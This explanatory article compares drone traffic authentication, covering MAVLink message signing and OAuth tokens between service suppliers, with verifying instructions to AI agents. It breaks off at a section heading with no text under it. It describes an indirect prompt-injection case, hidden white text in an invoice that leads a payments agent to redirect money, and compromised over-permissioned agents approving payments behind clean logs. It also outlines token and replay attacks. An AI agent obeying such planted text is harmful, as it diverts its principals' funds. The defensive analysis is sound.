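# Drone traffic management as a precedent for authenticating instructions to AI agents

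## What has to be proved about an instruction

Drone traffic management, or UTM, is the network of services through which drone operators share flight plans and positions, largely without human air traffic controllers. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, accounts and networks. In both, a machine may act on a message from elsewhere before a person has seen it. Engineers have been testing ways to prove who sent UTM messages since 2015, when NASA circulated its first draft requirements for signed flight plans. People who build AI agents now face much of the same problem.

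Before a delivery drone acts on a radio command to change course, it has to verify that the command came from the pilot's ground station, that nobody altered it on the way, that it isn't a recording of an earlier command, and that the sender has authority over this drone at this moment. The sender may lack that authority even when nobody is cheating. Under *UTM ConOps v2* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan for drone traffic, more than one remote pilot may take control of a drone, so a command from a genuine pilot may still come from the wrong one.

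Suppose an agent has access to a company's email and payments, and a supplier emails asking the company to pay an invoice for $4,800. The same four questions apply: who sent the email, whether it changed on the way, whether it is new, and whether the sender had the authority. But a supplier can only request payment. The company decides whether to pay, so the agent has to avoid treating the request as approval.

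### One invoice, several ways to go wrong

Authentication is checking who sent a message, or who someone is. Integrity means that nobody has changed the message, by accident or on purpose, since the sender wrote it. Either can fail without the other. Suppose the supplier logs in to the company's billing portal and uploads the invoice, and a thief with access to the portal then swaps the bank account number. The supplier was authenticated, but the agent reads an invoice with the thief's account number on it. Or suppose a fraudster emails an invoice under the supplier's name with a checksum, a number computed from the file that changes if the file does. The checksum matches, so the file arrived intact, but the supplier never sent it.

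A message can pass both tests and still do harm the second time it arrives. If someone resends last month's genuine invoice, the agent may pay it twice. The usual guard against such a replay is to include a timestamp, an expiry date or a single-use number in the part of the message that the check covers.

Authorization means deciding whether an identified party may take a particular action. Suppose a marketing employee, whose identity is not in doubt, tells the agent to pay the $4,800, but marketing staff may approve only $500. The message is authentic, intact and fresh, and the agent should still refuse. A shared password creates the reverse problem, because the payment system accepts it as permission to pay but cannot identify which member of the finance team is using it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards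 and Technology (NIST), describes the practice of people giving agents their own credentials as already common.

Non-repudiation is evidence that keeps a party from credibly denying that it sent or received a message. It matters mostly in later disputes. If the finance director approves the invoice and later denies it, the company can produce a log, but the director can answer that an administrator could have edited it. In *Non-Repudiation for Drone-Related Data*, a NASA memorandum, Rios, Jung and Johnson (2022) work through a similar dispute, in which two drones collide and hit structures on the ground. One operator's traffic service claims that it never received the other's flight plan, which would have warned it of the risk. The other service has a log of sending the plan, but such logs are typically plain text files and easy to fake. They acknowledge that denials of this kind seldom affect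 flight safety and may rank below many other attacks. They argue for non-repudiation because of liability, and because companies may not join a system whose records nobody can trust. Non-repudiation does not show that the sender had authority. If the marketing employee signs the approval, the employee cannot credibly deny having done so, but the approval still exceeds the limit.

Rios and colleagues start from seven security requirements for aviation data set by an association of air navigation providers: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authentication, authorization, traceability and non-repudiation. AI agents need instruction provenance, which the list does not include as a separate requirement. Instruction provenance is evidence of which principal issued an instruction and how it reached the agent. A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an instruction is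 given. Traceability is the closest requirement on the list.

An instruction can pass every other check and still fail on provenance. A finance director asks an agent to pay the month's invoices. One invoice arrives exactly as the supplier sent it, but someone at the supplier has added a line in tiny white type telling any AI system that reads the file to send the money to a different account. The agent does so, and the payment system receives a fresh, intact request from the company's own agent, within the agent's limits. The supplier's signature on the file would not have helped, because it would have been genuine.

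In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if a principal had written it. In direct injection, the attacker types the text straight into the agent's input. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for controls against both, and propose tracking where prompts and other inputs came from so that a system can weigh the risk before the agent acts. Later records may not expose the problem. The trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on government guidance about agents, describes scenarios in which compromised agents with too many permissions approve payments or change contracts while the audit logs look legitimate.

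### Keys, certificates and tokens

The simplest cryptographic check is a message authentication code, which uses a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender computes a short value *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m*, and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the message has changed, even by one digit, the values will not match, and someone without the key has no practical way to produce a matching value. The code therefore provides both integrity and authentication between two parties who trust each other. It cannot settle a dispute between them, because the receiver also holds the key and could have made the value itself.

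A digital signature avoids this by using two keys, a private key that the signer keeps and a matching public key that the signer publishes. Only someone with the private key can produce *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), but anyone can run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the message is unchanged and the matching private key made the signature. Signatures are useful as evidence because an auditor can run the same test later without being able to forge anything. But a signature shows only which key was used, so a thief who has the key can sign as its owner. The sender's signature also doesn't prove that the message arrived. The recipient has to sign a reply to prove that, which is why Rios and colleagues propose signing responses as well as requests and tying each response to its request.

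A public key is a long number that does not identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted authority, that a public key belongs to a named party. The receiver therefore depends on how carefully the authority checked that claim. If a fraudster registers a company with a name close to the supplier's and obtains a certificate for it, every signature from that company will verify correctly.

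Permission is usually sent separately in an access token, a signed, expiring credential that specifies what its holder may do at a particular service. The company's agent might have one that allows it to read invoices and make payments of up to $5,000 until 6 p.m. The token carries the signature of its issuer, not of whoever presents it. Many tokens therefore work for any person or system that gets hold of them, as NIST warns.

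Revocation means withdrawing a key, certificate or token before it expires, for example after a theft. The hard part is notifying everyone who would otherwise keep accepting it.

The FAA's *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation* (2023), a set of slides for drone companies, assigns authentication, integrity and non-repudiation to signatures and certificates, and authorization to access tokens. It lists revocation among the matters the industry still had to agree on. It does not cover the kind of provenance that matters for an agent, which is whether the signer's own software picked up an instruction from somewhere it should not have.

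### Who gives orders to whom

NASA conceived drone traffic management in 2013. The FAA expects that there could eventually be millions of drone flights a day, far more than air traffic controllers could handle, and its plan concentrates on flights below 400 feet. The operator is the person or company responsible for an operation as a whole. The remote pilot, who may also be the operator, is responsible for the safety of each flight. The pilot uses a ground station, the computer and radio that send commands to the drone and receive data from it. A service supplier, or USS, provides traffic management services to operators and exchanges data with other suppliers. Operators can hire a supplier or run their own. The regulator sets the rules, publishes airspace restrictions and can demand data, but it does not direct flights.

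In drone traffic management, instructions and information take different routes. A command goes from the pilot through the ground station to the drone. A flight plan goes from an operator to a supplier, which passes it to other suppliers. Another operator's plan may lead a pilot to choose a different path, but it does not steer the pilot's drone. Both routes need protection. The Technology Innovation Institute's *A Framework for Safer Skies with Secure Unmanned Aircraft Traffic Management (UTM)* (2024) treats the drone, the ground station and the traffic services as parties that should each authenticate themselves to the others.

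The chain behind an AI agent starts with a developer, who builds the agent, writes its standing instructions and connects it to tools, which are software that acts outside the language model, such as a payment service. A user then gives the agent a task. For a larger job, an orchestrating agent may split the task among sub-agents, which call the tools. In the invoice example, the developer has set a spending limit, the finance director asks for the month's bills to be paid, and the orchestrating agent assigns one sub-agent to read the invoices and another to pay them. Each hand-off is a delegation, a grant of limited authority to an agent, which may pass part of it on.

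By the time the request reaches the payment service, the director is several steps away. If the sub-agent has logged in under the director's account, the service will record the payment under the director's name, even though the director may know nothing about it. NIST warns that running agents under a user's own account undermines non-repudiation in this way. Booth and colleagues ask, as an open question, how an organisation can tie an agent's actions back to a human authorization.

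The two chains match in places. The operator and the user both set a task that a machine carries out, and a tool call somewhat resembles a command to a drone. But the separation between instructions and information is much weaker for an agent than for a drone. Booth and colleagues describe agents as systems that take in instructions, gather more context from other sources, and may then act. A language model receives both the director's request and the supplier's invoice as text. A sentence in the invoice could therefore redirect the agent, as if a sentence in another operator's flight plan could turn the drone.

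Membership differs too. A drone traffic network has a known list of suppliers, and in the United States a regulator reviews them. The NIST project covers only agents inside an enterprise for now and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

### How far the drone precedent goes

Some of the drone schemes are in daily use. Since 2018 operators have been able to get near-instant permission through approved suppliers to fly in controlled airspace near airports. Suppliers also exchange flight plans to keep drones from colliding. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* covers a field test, from July 2022 to April 2023, of the standard for those exchanges. In a 2025 paper to the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States*, the US government reported that the FAA gave its first approvals in July 2024, to the services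 of Zipline and Wing, and accepted two more in October. By June 2025 twelve providers had joined the data-sharing agreement.

These approvals are limited. They are not certifications, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* page. The agency judges how much a service reduces risk, so that operators can cite its assessment when they apply for permission to fly. It leaves cybersecurity standards for these suppliers to the industry's own agreement. Operators still needed a waiver or exemption to fly beyond the pilot's sight when GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined the matter in early 2026. A proposed rule would make such flights routine. According to the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025), it would also create a path for approving and overseeing traffic service providers. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for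 Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

Signed messages between suppliers have a weaker standing. NASA included them in flight tests, and the FAA continued the trials in 2020. By December 2023 the FAA had judged that signing "should be achievable" in the working system. Rios and colleagues proposed detailed requirements, which they describe as not validated. Flying's *FAA-Backed Project Trials Cybersecurity System for Uncrewed Traffic Management* reports on another trial, by the software company Unifly, of a common set of security requirements for the industry.

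GAO notes that US rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight, a system called Remote ID. *DRIP Auth Formats* (2024), from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adds a way for observers to authenticate these broadcasts, even without an internet connection. Unlike a rule, however, such a specification is not binding until a regulator adopts it or a contract requires it.

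No one appears to have published a comparison between drone traffic management and the authentication of instructions to AI agents. *Towards the Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Traffic Management Systems (UTMs)* (Spalas, 2024) surveys the security of drone traffic and includes a section on AI issues, but has no section on AI agents. The closest work on the AI side is a NIST post that mentions approved "flight plans" for agents, which are lists of actions that a person accepts in advance instead of clicking "allow" at every step, but the post does not mention drones. The documented connection between the two fields is in shared web standards. The FAA slides and the NIST concept paper both name OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing access tokens, and NASA's memorandum uses NIST's definition of non-repudiation. The wider parallels, including the one between a changed course and a paid invoice, are inferences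 from two separate literatures.

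## Signed commands from the ground station to the drone

Many drones receive their commands through MAVLink, an open protocol for messages between ground stations and drones. Version 1 gave drones no way to check who had sent a command. Alias Robotics' *RVD#3316* (2020), an entry in a database of robot vulnerabilities, rates this flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2020-10282, as critical.

MAVLink 2 added optional message signing. The ground station and the drone share one secret key, which they use to attach a message authentication code, rather than a digital signature, to each message. The code is short enough for slow radios and cheap flight computers, but it proves less about who sent a command than a digital signature would.

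### What signing adds to a message

MAVLink's protocol specification, *Message Signing (Authentication)*, defines a signed message as an ordinary message with 13 extra bytes at the end. MathWorks' *mavlinksigning*, a manual page for the engineering software MATLAB, prints an example byte by byte. The message is a heartbeat, which a drone sends regularly to show it is still connected. Signing lengthens it from 21 bytes to 34.

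| Part | Size | Bytes in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 10 bytes | 253 9 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | Gives the sender's number and the type of message, and marks the message as signed |
| Payload | 9 bytes | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 3 | Holds the content |
| Checksum | 2 bytes | 86 89 | Catches transmission errors |
| Link number | 1 byte | 1 | Identifies the channel, such as a particular radio |
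| Timestamp | 6 bytes | 195 91 248 140 109 32 | Gives the time of sending |
| Check value | 6 bytes | 81 50 251 137 123 200 | Shows that the sender had the key |

The checksum does not protect against an attacker, who can recompute it after changing the message. The timestamp is a 48-bit number that counts units of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015. The timestamp in the example, read lowest byte first, is 35,654,888,610,755, which is April 19, 2026, at 17:21:26. The count runs out in 2104.

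To make the check value, the sender joins the key and the message and puts them through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any data into a 256-bit number:

check value = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp)

Here + means joining pieces of data end to end. The key is 32 bytes long and is not sent with the message, and there is no known practical way to recover it from the result. The calculation is simpler than HMAC, the standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function, although Alias Robotics' entry calls it HMAC.

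An attacker without the key could try guessing the check value. There are 2^48 possible values, so each guess has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of being right. Someone who sent 1,000 forged commands a second for a year would have about a 1 in 8,900 chance of getting at least one accepted.

A random 32-byte key has 2^256 possible values, but the specification also lets users type in a phrase, which the software hashes to make the key. A key made this way may be much easier to guess, because an attacker only has to guess the phrase.

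### One command and a recording of it

When a pilot tells a delivery drone to change course, the ground station writes the command, marks it as signed and adds the link number. It then adds a timestamp, which must be at least one unit higher than the last one it used on that link. Finally, it computes the check value and sends the message.

The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the command if the two check values differ. It also discards the command if the timestamp is earlier than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own time. Otherwise, it accepts the command and stores the timestamp.

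Suppose an attacker records the command and plays it back ten minutes later. The check value is still correct because the message has not changed, but the drone discards the message because its timestamp is too old. The attacker cannot update the timestamp, since that would require a new check value.

The drone records the latest timestamp for each link separately. Otherwise, it would wrongly reject a command sent over a slow radio if a later message had already arrived over Wi-Fi. But separate records could let an attacker record a command on one channel and replay it on another. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)*, a guide for programmers, explains how the link number prevents this. The check value covers the link number, and all the drone's channels use the same list of timestamps, so the drone compares a radio message replayed over Wi-Fi with the radio link's latest timestamp. However,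 if two ground-station programs happen to choose the same link number, the drone may reject many of their genuine messages as out of date.

All of this depends on the drone having roughly the right time, and many drones don't have it when they start up. Under the specification, drones should save the timestamp regularly, ideally every minute, and start from the saved value or the system clock, whichever is later. PX4, an open-source autopilot (the software that flies the drone), saves the timestamp only when it receives a new key and when it shuts down normally, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. Most people turn a drone off by pulling out the battery instead, so the saved time usually dates from the day they installed the key. This makes the drone less able to reject old recorded commands just after it restarts.

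Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, tested signing on a simulated 5G network in which an attacker-controlled base station rewrote navigation commands on their way to the drone. Without signing, the drone went where the attacker wanted while everything looked normal at the ground station. With signing, the drone refused the altered commands. Commands took about 19 to 20 milliseconds with or without signing. The drone was a computer script, however, so the result does not show how much work signing would be for a small flight computer. When Sonaglio and colleagues set the ground station's clock back to January 1, 2020, the drone refused the station's genuine commands too.

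### A protection that was off by default

These checks work only if signing is turned on. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency published on March 31, describes a flaw in PX4, which accepted unsigned messages by default. Anyone who could reach a drone's MAVLink connection could therefore send it any message, including one that opens a command line on the flight computer. Dolev Aviv of the security company Cyviation reported the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2026-1579. CISA scored its severity at 9.8 out of 10 and knew of no attacks that had used it.

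PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* lists what an attacker could do over an open link, including replacing the drone's mission, deleting files, disarming the motors and crashing the drone. PX4 leaves the link open to make development and testing easier, and it holds the companies that build drones with its software responsible for securing them.

The advisory says PX4 already provides signing, but that may not have been much help to people using 1.16.0, the version it lists as affected. An earlier edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes a signing setting that was off by default, but PX4's release notes for version 1.17 do not mention message signing, and those for version 1.18 describe a reworked form that turns on when the drone has a valid key. Some users may therefore have needed newer development code to follow the advice.

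PX4 now recommends two kinds of protection, which companies can use separately or together. One is to run MAVLink over an encrypted radio or a virtual private network, which hides the traffic and prevents forgery if the encryption is authenticated. The other is MAVLink signing, which prevents forgery but leaves commands and flight data readable to anyone listening. PX4 notes that nobody has audited its implementation of signing, although the protocol itself was audited as a draft.

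The 5G test suggests that encryption has to cover the whole route between the ground station and the drone. When Sonaglio and colleagues encrypted only the stretch between the base station and the network core, the attacker still altered the commands before they reached that stretch.

A drone without a signing key has nothing to verify a new one against, so PX4 accepts the first key from anyone who can reach the drone. PX4 therefore advises operators to install the key over a trusted connection, such as a USB cable, before they use the drone on an open link. After that, any key change must come in a message signed with the current key, and PX4 refuses all changes while the drone is armed. An operator who loses the key has to delete it from the drone's memory card or reinstall the software through a debug port.

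ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, makes it easier to recover from a lost key. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, signing does not apply to USB connections, so the owner can plug in a cable and set a new key. PX4 requires signatures over USB as well. Neither system offers much protection against someone with physical access to the drone.

When signing is on, PX4 also accepts four kinds of unsigned message, because some of the equipment that sends them cannot sign. Heartbeats and radio status reports are accepted on any link. Reports of nearby aircraft and collision warnings are accepted only on a link that the operator has set up for a traffic receiver, a device that picks up signals from other aircraft. The earlier edition of the page allowed those two on every link. According to the PX4 documentation, without the restriction anyone on a radio or network link could invent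 aircraft for the drone to avoid. Someone who can reach the traffic receiver's link can still do this, so a drone that checks every command from its pilot may still change its path because of an unauthenticated report.

### Disputed flaws in the software

Software may not implement the specification correctly. In *Exploiting the Vulnerabilities in MAVLink Protocol for UAV Hijacking* (2024), Du, Ge and colleagues reported faults in how Mission Planner, a well-known ground-station program, updates keys, and in how a simulated ArduPilot drone checks timestamps. They proposed several countermeasures, including public-key signatures.

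Du had raised these problems on the MAVLink developers' forum that September, in *Some Vulnerabilities about MAVLink Protocol v2.0* (2024). The maintainers disagreed with parts of the report. They said Mission Planner keeps using an old key on purpose, because a user may not want to lose contact with the drone immediately. They also considered weak passphrases a matter for users and ground-station software, although Mission Planner's maintainer agreed that a strength indicator would help.

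The question about timestamps was harder to settle. One maintainer pointed to code in the standard library that rejects old messages. Another suspected that Du had tested a connection on which the simulated drone skips all signing checks, as a real ArduPilot drone does over USB. Du repeated the test on the connection the maintainer recommended and reported the same result. In October the maintainer wrote that it might be a known issue and that he had asked a colleague to look into it. The discussion ends there, without establishing whether the fault affected real drones. One of Du's examples, a message dated 2030, would not break the published rules, which reject only timestamps that are too old.

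### Which key holder sent it?

Suppose two pilots at different ground stations can both control the same delivery drone, as the FAA's plan allows. The drone receives a correctly signed command to land, and afterwards each pilot says the other sent it. The command includes a sender number, which the signature covers, so an outsider could not have altered the number. But both ground stations have the signing key, so either could have put the other's number in the command and signed it.

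In PX4, every device that communicates through the autopilot needs the same signing key. These devices may include a camera or an onboard computer as well as the ground stations, and any of them could sign a command to the drone. According to PX4, a valid signature proves only that the sender had the key, not which device sent the command. A rule that only the ground station may order a landing would therefore not stop a compromised camera, because the camera could sign the order as the ground station. According to Alias Robotics' entry, the whole system becomes unreliable if an attacker compromises one device and its key. Every device that shares the key then needs a new one, which a later section discusses.

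The drone's records would not settle the argument between the pilots either. MAVLink's developers recommend that software remove the 13 bytes before saving messages in a flight log, so that attackers cannot study the check values. The log therefore does not show that a command was authentic. Even if it kept the check values, anyone with the key could have made them afterwards. Signing helps the drone reject forged commands during a flight, but it does not provide the non-repudiation that NASA wanted for disputes between operators.

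If each ground station had its own key, the drone could identify which station's key had signed a command. The protocol allows a drone to hold several keys, although the standard C and Python libraries support only one per link. An outside investigator still could not be sure which station had signed the command, because the drone would also hold a copy of every key, and the signature could have been made with that copy.

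Digital signatures would solve that problem, and MAVLink's developers discussed public-key cryptography at length before they adopted the current scheme. In the exchange with Du, a maintainer explained that the main obstacle was the devices' limited resources. Most new flight computers that ArduPilot supports still use a chip from 2011. The size of the signatures can also be a problem. *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a proposal on an ArduPilot forum, would add signatures of 4,627 bytes to critical commands so that operators could prove who sent them. These signatures are unusually large because they are meant to withstand quantum computers.

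### The same problem with a shared API key

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to an online service to identify its account. Suppose twelve people in a company's finance and marketing teams use one API key to instruct a payments agent, and one of them tells it to pay a $4,800 invoice. The service cannot tell whether the request came from the finance director or from a marketing employee who may approve at most $500. The comparison with MAVLink is an inference from how the two kinds of key work.

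The request might include a user's name, but if anyone with the key could enter any name, it would be no more reliable than MAVLink's sender number. The service also could not enforce separate spending limits. If it allowed payments of $4,800 so that the director could make them, it would allow them for all twelve people.

In some ways a plain API key offers less protection than MAVLink signing. The ground station never transmits its key with a command, whereas a program typically includes the API key in every request, so anyone who can read one request can make more. An encrypted connection hides the key in transit, but the key may still end up in a log or a shared file. The API key also doesn't depend on the content of the request. If software between the user and the service changed the amount from $480 to $4,800, the key would still be valid. With MAVLink signing, the check value would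 no longer match after such a change, and the timestamp would expose a repeated request. A service that uses plain API keys has to add those protections separately.

The agent service can solve this problem more easily because it does not have to run on a small flight computer or send its messages over a slow radio. It can give each of the twelve people their own key or login, and could then apply the $500 limit to the marketing employee and the higher limit to the director.

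## Access tokens between drone traffic services

The ground stations that control a drone may all share one key, but the companies that exchange flight plans, called service suppliers, each have their own credentials. A supplier uses its credentials to get an access token, which it presents to other suppliers when it asks for their data. They can check from the token which supplier is asking and what it may do.

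NASA's *UAS Service Supplier Framework for Authentication and Authorization* (Rios, Smith and Venkatesan, 2019) builds this arrangement on OAuth 2.0, a web standard in which an authorization server issues tokens that other services accept. The standard also lets people give a calendar app access to their email without sharing their password. The framework was a reference document, and its requirements still needed review before anyone used them in a working system.

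The standards body ASTM International later set common rules for the exchange. Its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21) covers how suppliers share flight plans, warn each other about drones that have left their planned airspace, and pass on airspace restrictions. ASTM estimates that planning flights around one another this way makes midair collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often flights go wrong.

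InterUSS is an open-source project that provides software for the parts of the network that suppliers share, and tests for the suppliers themselves. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, introduced the original version during NASA's flight tests, according to *UAS Service Supplier Specification* (Rios, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The project later moved to the Linux Foundation, which gave it wider industry support and more independent management.

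### From a login to another supplier's flight plan

Suppose a delivery company wants to fly a drone over a neighborhood where another company's survey drone may also be flying. The two companies use different traffic service suppliers, so the delivery company's supplier has to find out about the survey flight to plan around it.

To get an access token, a supplier first proves its identity to the authorization server, either with a secret that works like a password or with a private key and a certificate. The FAA's *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation* slides (2023) recommend strong authentication, such as a digital signature, and describe usernames and passwords as probably inadequate. No person logs in at this stage. The suppliers use OAuth's client credentials grant, a procedure for programs that deal directly with other programs.

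The delivery supplier then asks for a token, saying which service it wants to contact and what it wants permission to do. Wing's *Demo Wing OAuth server* (2019) describes an early demonstration server for this step. The server returned an error if the supplier asked for a permission it had not been given. Otherwise it sent a token that lasted 30 minutes.

The first token is for the discovery service, a shared index of flights. The delivery supplier sends it the token along with the area and times of the planned delivery. The discovery service replies with a list of flights in that area, including which supplier manages each one and where to request its details. InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization* explains that the service does not store details of flights, so it cannot provide the flight plans. This protects the privacy of operators and their customers.

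The delivery supplier therefore has to ask the survey supplier, which requires a second token because the first works only at the discovery service. The survey supplier checks the second token and returns the blocks of airspace the survey drone will use, the times, and a version number for the plan.

Finally, the delivery supplier plans a route and registers it with the discovery service. The registration has to include the current version number of every relevant flight nearby. These numbers are a separate proof from the token. They show that the supplier had the latest plans, because an outdated plan would have an outdated number, but not that the new route avoids the other flights. Suppliers can leave the numbers out when a drone has already strayed from its planned airspace, since they may not be able to plan around other flights.

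### What the token contains

The token is a short piece of text in three parts: a header that specifies the signature algorithm, a set of fields, and the authorization server's signature over both. The fields are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains the token can read them. Here is what the delivery supplier's second token might contain. The names "uss1" and "uss2" come from InterUSS's *Dummy OAuth*, a stand-in authorization server for developers.

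| Field | Sample value | Meaning | What the survey supplier does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | auth.example.com | The server that issued the token | Checks that this is the network's authorization server |
| sub (subject) | uss1 | The delivery supplier | Records who made the request |
| aud (audience) | uss2.example.com | The only service where the token is valid | Checks that this is its own address |
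| scope | utm.strategic_coordination | Permission to exchange flight plans | Checks that the permission covers the request |
| exp (expiry) | 1796135400 | December 1, 2026, at 14:30 UTC, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Checks that this time has not passed |
| jti (token ID) | 7c2e41d9 | A number unique to this token | Can use it to find the token in its logs |

The survey supplier must verify the signature with the authorization server's public key before relying on any of these fields, which it can do without contacting the server. It must not choose the verification method based on the token's header, because an attacker can rewrite the header. An attacker might set the algorithm to "none" and omit the signature, hoping the receiver will skip the check. Or the attacker might change the algorithm to a message authentication code and compute the code with the server's public key as the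 secret key. A careless receiver would check the code with the same public key, and the values would match. The survey supplier can prevent both attacks by accepting only the algorithm the network has chosen. The interface definition for the ASTM standard specifies RS256, a type of digital signature.

The audience field protects suppliers from each other. Without it, the survey supplier could present the token it has just received to a third supplier and pass itself off as the delivery supplier. NASA's 2019 specification, by Rios and colleagues, also required suppliers to delete all traces of another supplier's token once it had served its purpose.

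Neither measure stops a thief from using a stolen token at the survey supplier, because these are normally bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. One solution is to tie the token to the delivery supplier's certificate, so that only the holder of the matching private key can use it. Another is to make tokens expire quickly. The ASTM interface allows tokens to last up to an hour, while *A Systematic Security Testing Approach for InterUSS-based environments* (de Miranda, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) recommends 5 to 15 minutes.

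Shorter token lifetimes mean more requests to the authorization server. Suppose a supplier is in constant contact with eleven others and the discovery service, and replaces each token when it expires. It would make 12 requests an hour with one-hour tokens and 144 with five-minute tokens. NASA was concerned that too many requests could slow the whole network, so it told suppliers in its specification to keep using a token until at least half its lifetime had passed.

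A supplier also needs a reasonably accurate clock to check a token's expiry time, as a drone does to check MAVLink timestamps. NASA's specification deferred the question of how suppliers should synchronize their clocks.

### Who runs the authorization server

Whoever runs the authorization server controls who can take part in the network, because a supplier without tokens cannot get other suppliers' flight plans. In NASA's 2019 design, suppliers got their tokens from a server connected to the government's data system for drone traffic.

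In its 2022–2023 field test, the FAA split the job between two servers, one for exchanges between suppliers and one for its own requests for data, according to its *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023). A single company in the drone traffic industry hosted the first server. This worked, although NASA had difficulty connecting because of its internal IT policies. The FAA suggested a neutral host for future systems, because a host that also manages flights could have a conflict of interest. Such a host might, for example, be slow to admit a competitor.

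The FAA's slides from its December 2023 meeting with the industry's consortium of operators list points that were still undecided. These included how suppliers should authenticate themselves, which OAuth procedures they should use, how long tokens should last and how reliable the server must be. Also undecided were who would govern the server, how suppliers would join and leave, who would manage permissions and what access the FAA would have. The FAA left it to the industry to agree on these points and bring it a proposal that it could concur with, but it wanted to be able to audit the server and have a supplier's access removed. It also suggested connecting the server to the industry's automated tests, so that a supplier's approval results would determine its permissions.

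The industry has since adopted a data-sharing agreement adapted from an international template. The US government told ICAO that two committees oversee the arrangement, one operational and one technical. Each supplier that has signed has representatives on them, and the FAA and NASA observe. A new supplier has to sign the agreement and pass InterUSS's tests before the FAA will move its application forward. The public accounts of this process do not identify who hosts the authorization server.

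### Testing the checks

Tokens are useful only if suppliers reject invalid ones, and the FAA's field test did not establish that they do. The FAA had planned to measure how often suppliers accepted messages with invalid tokens, which would have required a participant to send some deliberately, but it dropped this measurement from the final test. The FAA's server issued 356 access tokens during the trial, which shows that suppliers could obtain tokens but is little evidence of how carefully anyone checked them.

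A 2026 study by de Miranda and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 5G test of MAVLink signing, describes how to test whether services check tokens properly. They set up InterUSS's test network on a local computer, using the project's mock suppliers, and then wrote a testing guide for people who run such networks. Testers following the guide check whether services accept a token that has expired, has a missing or altered signature, or has a changed algorithm. They also try using a token at the wrong service and for an action outside its scope. Other tests cover the authorization server, the logs, and the database behind the discovery service.

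They tried the guide on the test network and reported several problems, including insecure communication between database machines, an improper OAuth procedure and an exposed private key. Each could be serious in a live system. An attacker who could alter messages between the database machines might change the shared index of flights without a token. If the exposed key were the one that signs tokens, anyone who found it could issue a token in any supplier's name.

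But InterUSS makes its test network insecure on purpose, so these findings show that the guide can detect such problems, not that working drone networks have them. The study also does not give results for each token test. De Miranda and colleagues plan to try the guide on live systems next.

### What US law would add

In the United States, suppliers currently exchange flight plans under the industry's agreement and the FAA's limited approvals. In August 2025, the FAA published a proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight that would give this exchange a firmer legal basis. Part 108 would govern the flights, and Part 146 would create certificates for companies that provide automated data services, including traffic management.

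Part 146 would require a service provider to have a cybersecurity policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025). The policy would have to cover protecting systems from unauthorized access, limiting employees to the access their jobs require, and responding to attacks. The provider would also have to measure how well the policy works. The FAA would accept ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard, as one way to comply.

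Providers would also have to notify the FAA of unscheduled outages and of any unauthorized access to their networks, devices or data, even if it did not affect the service. Using a stolen token to read flight plans would probably count as unauthorized access. Drone operators would have similar duties under Part 108, with a deadline of 96 hours from when an incident happened, so an operator that took five days to notice a break-in would already be late. None of the duties Crowell & Moring describe deals specifically with tokens or the authorization server, so the industry would probably still have to settle those details itself.

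The White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the rule since July 10, 2026, and had not finished by December 3, according to Ryan.

### The supplier's name, not the pilot's

Suppose the delivery supplier has forty operators as customers, and one of them files a plan for a flight it has no right to make. The plan reaches other suppliers with a valid token whose subject is "uss1", as it would be for any of the other thirty-nine. The flight's record gives the managing supplier, the airspace, the times and the priority, but the standard interface has no field for the operator or the pilot. To find out who chose the flight, another supplier or an investigator has to ask the delivery supplier and rely on its answer.

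The other suppliers also rely on the delivery supplier to check its customers. NASA's specification required each supplier to ensure that the drones it supported were registered (with an exception for hobby flights) and that their flight plans followed the rules. It did not require suppliers to check drones that used another supplier, and Rios and colleagues thought suppliers probably would not have access to the registration data needed to do so.

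The token doesn't cover the content of the flight plan either. If software at the delivery supplier changed the route by mistake, the token would still be valid. The next section describes signed flight plans, which address this problem.

OAuth systems can identify individual people. In the FAA's field test, authorized users could look up mock registration data by a drone's serial number. Their software sent the FAA an identity token for the person making the request, and the FAA's service limited the results to what that person was allowed to see. Suppliers do not identify individual people this way when they exchange flight plans, in which one company's program requests data from another's.

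The same gap would exist if an AI agent obtained its tokens through the client credentials grant. The token would identify the company's agent, but a payment service could not tell from it who had asked for the payment, just as it could not with a shared API key.

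## Signed flight plans and signed agent requests

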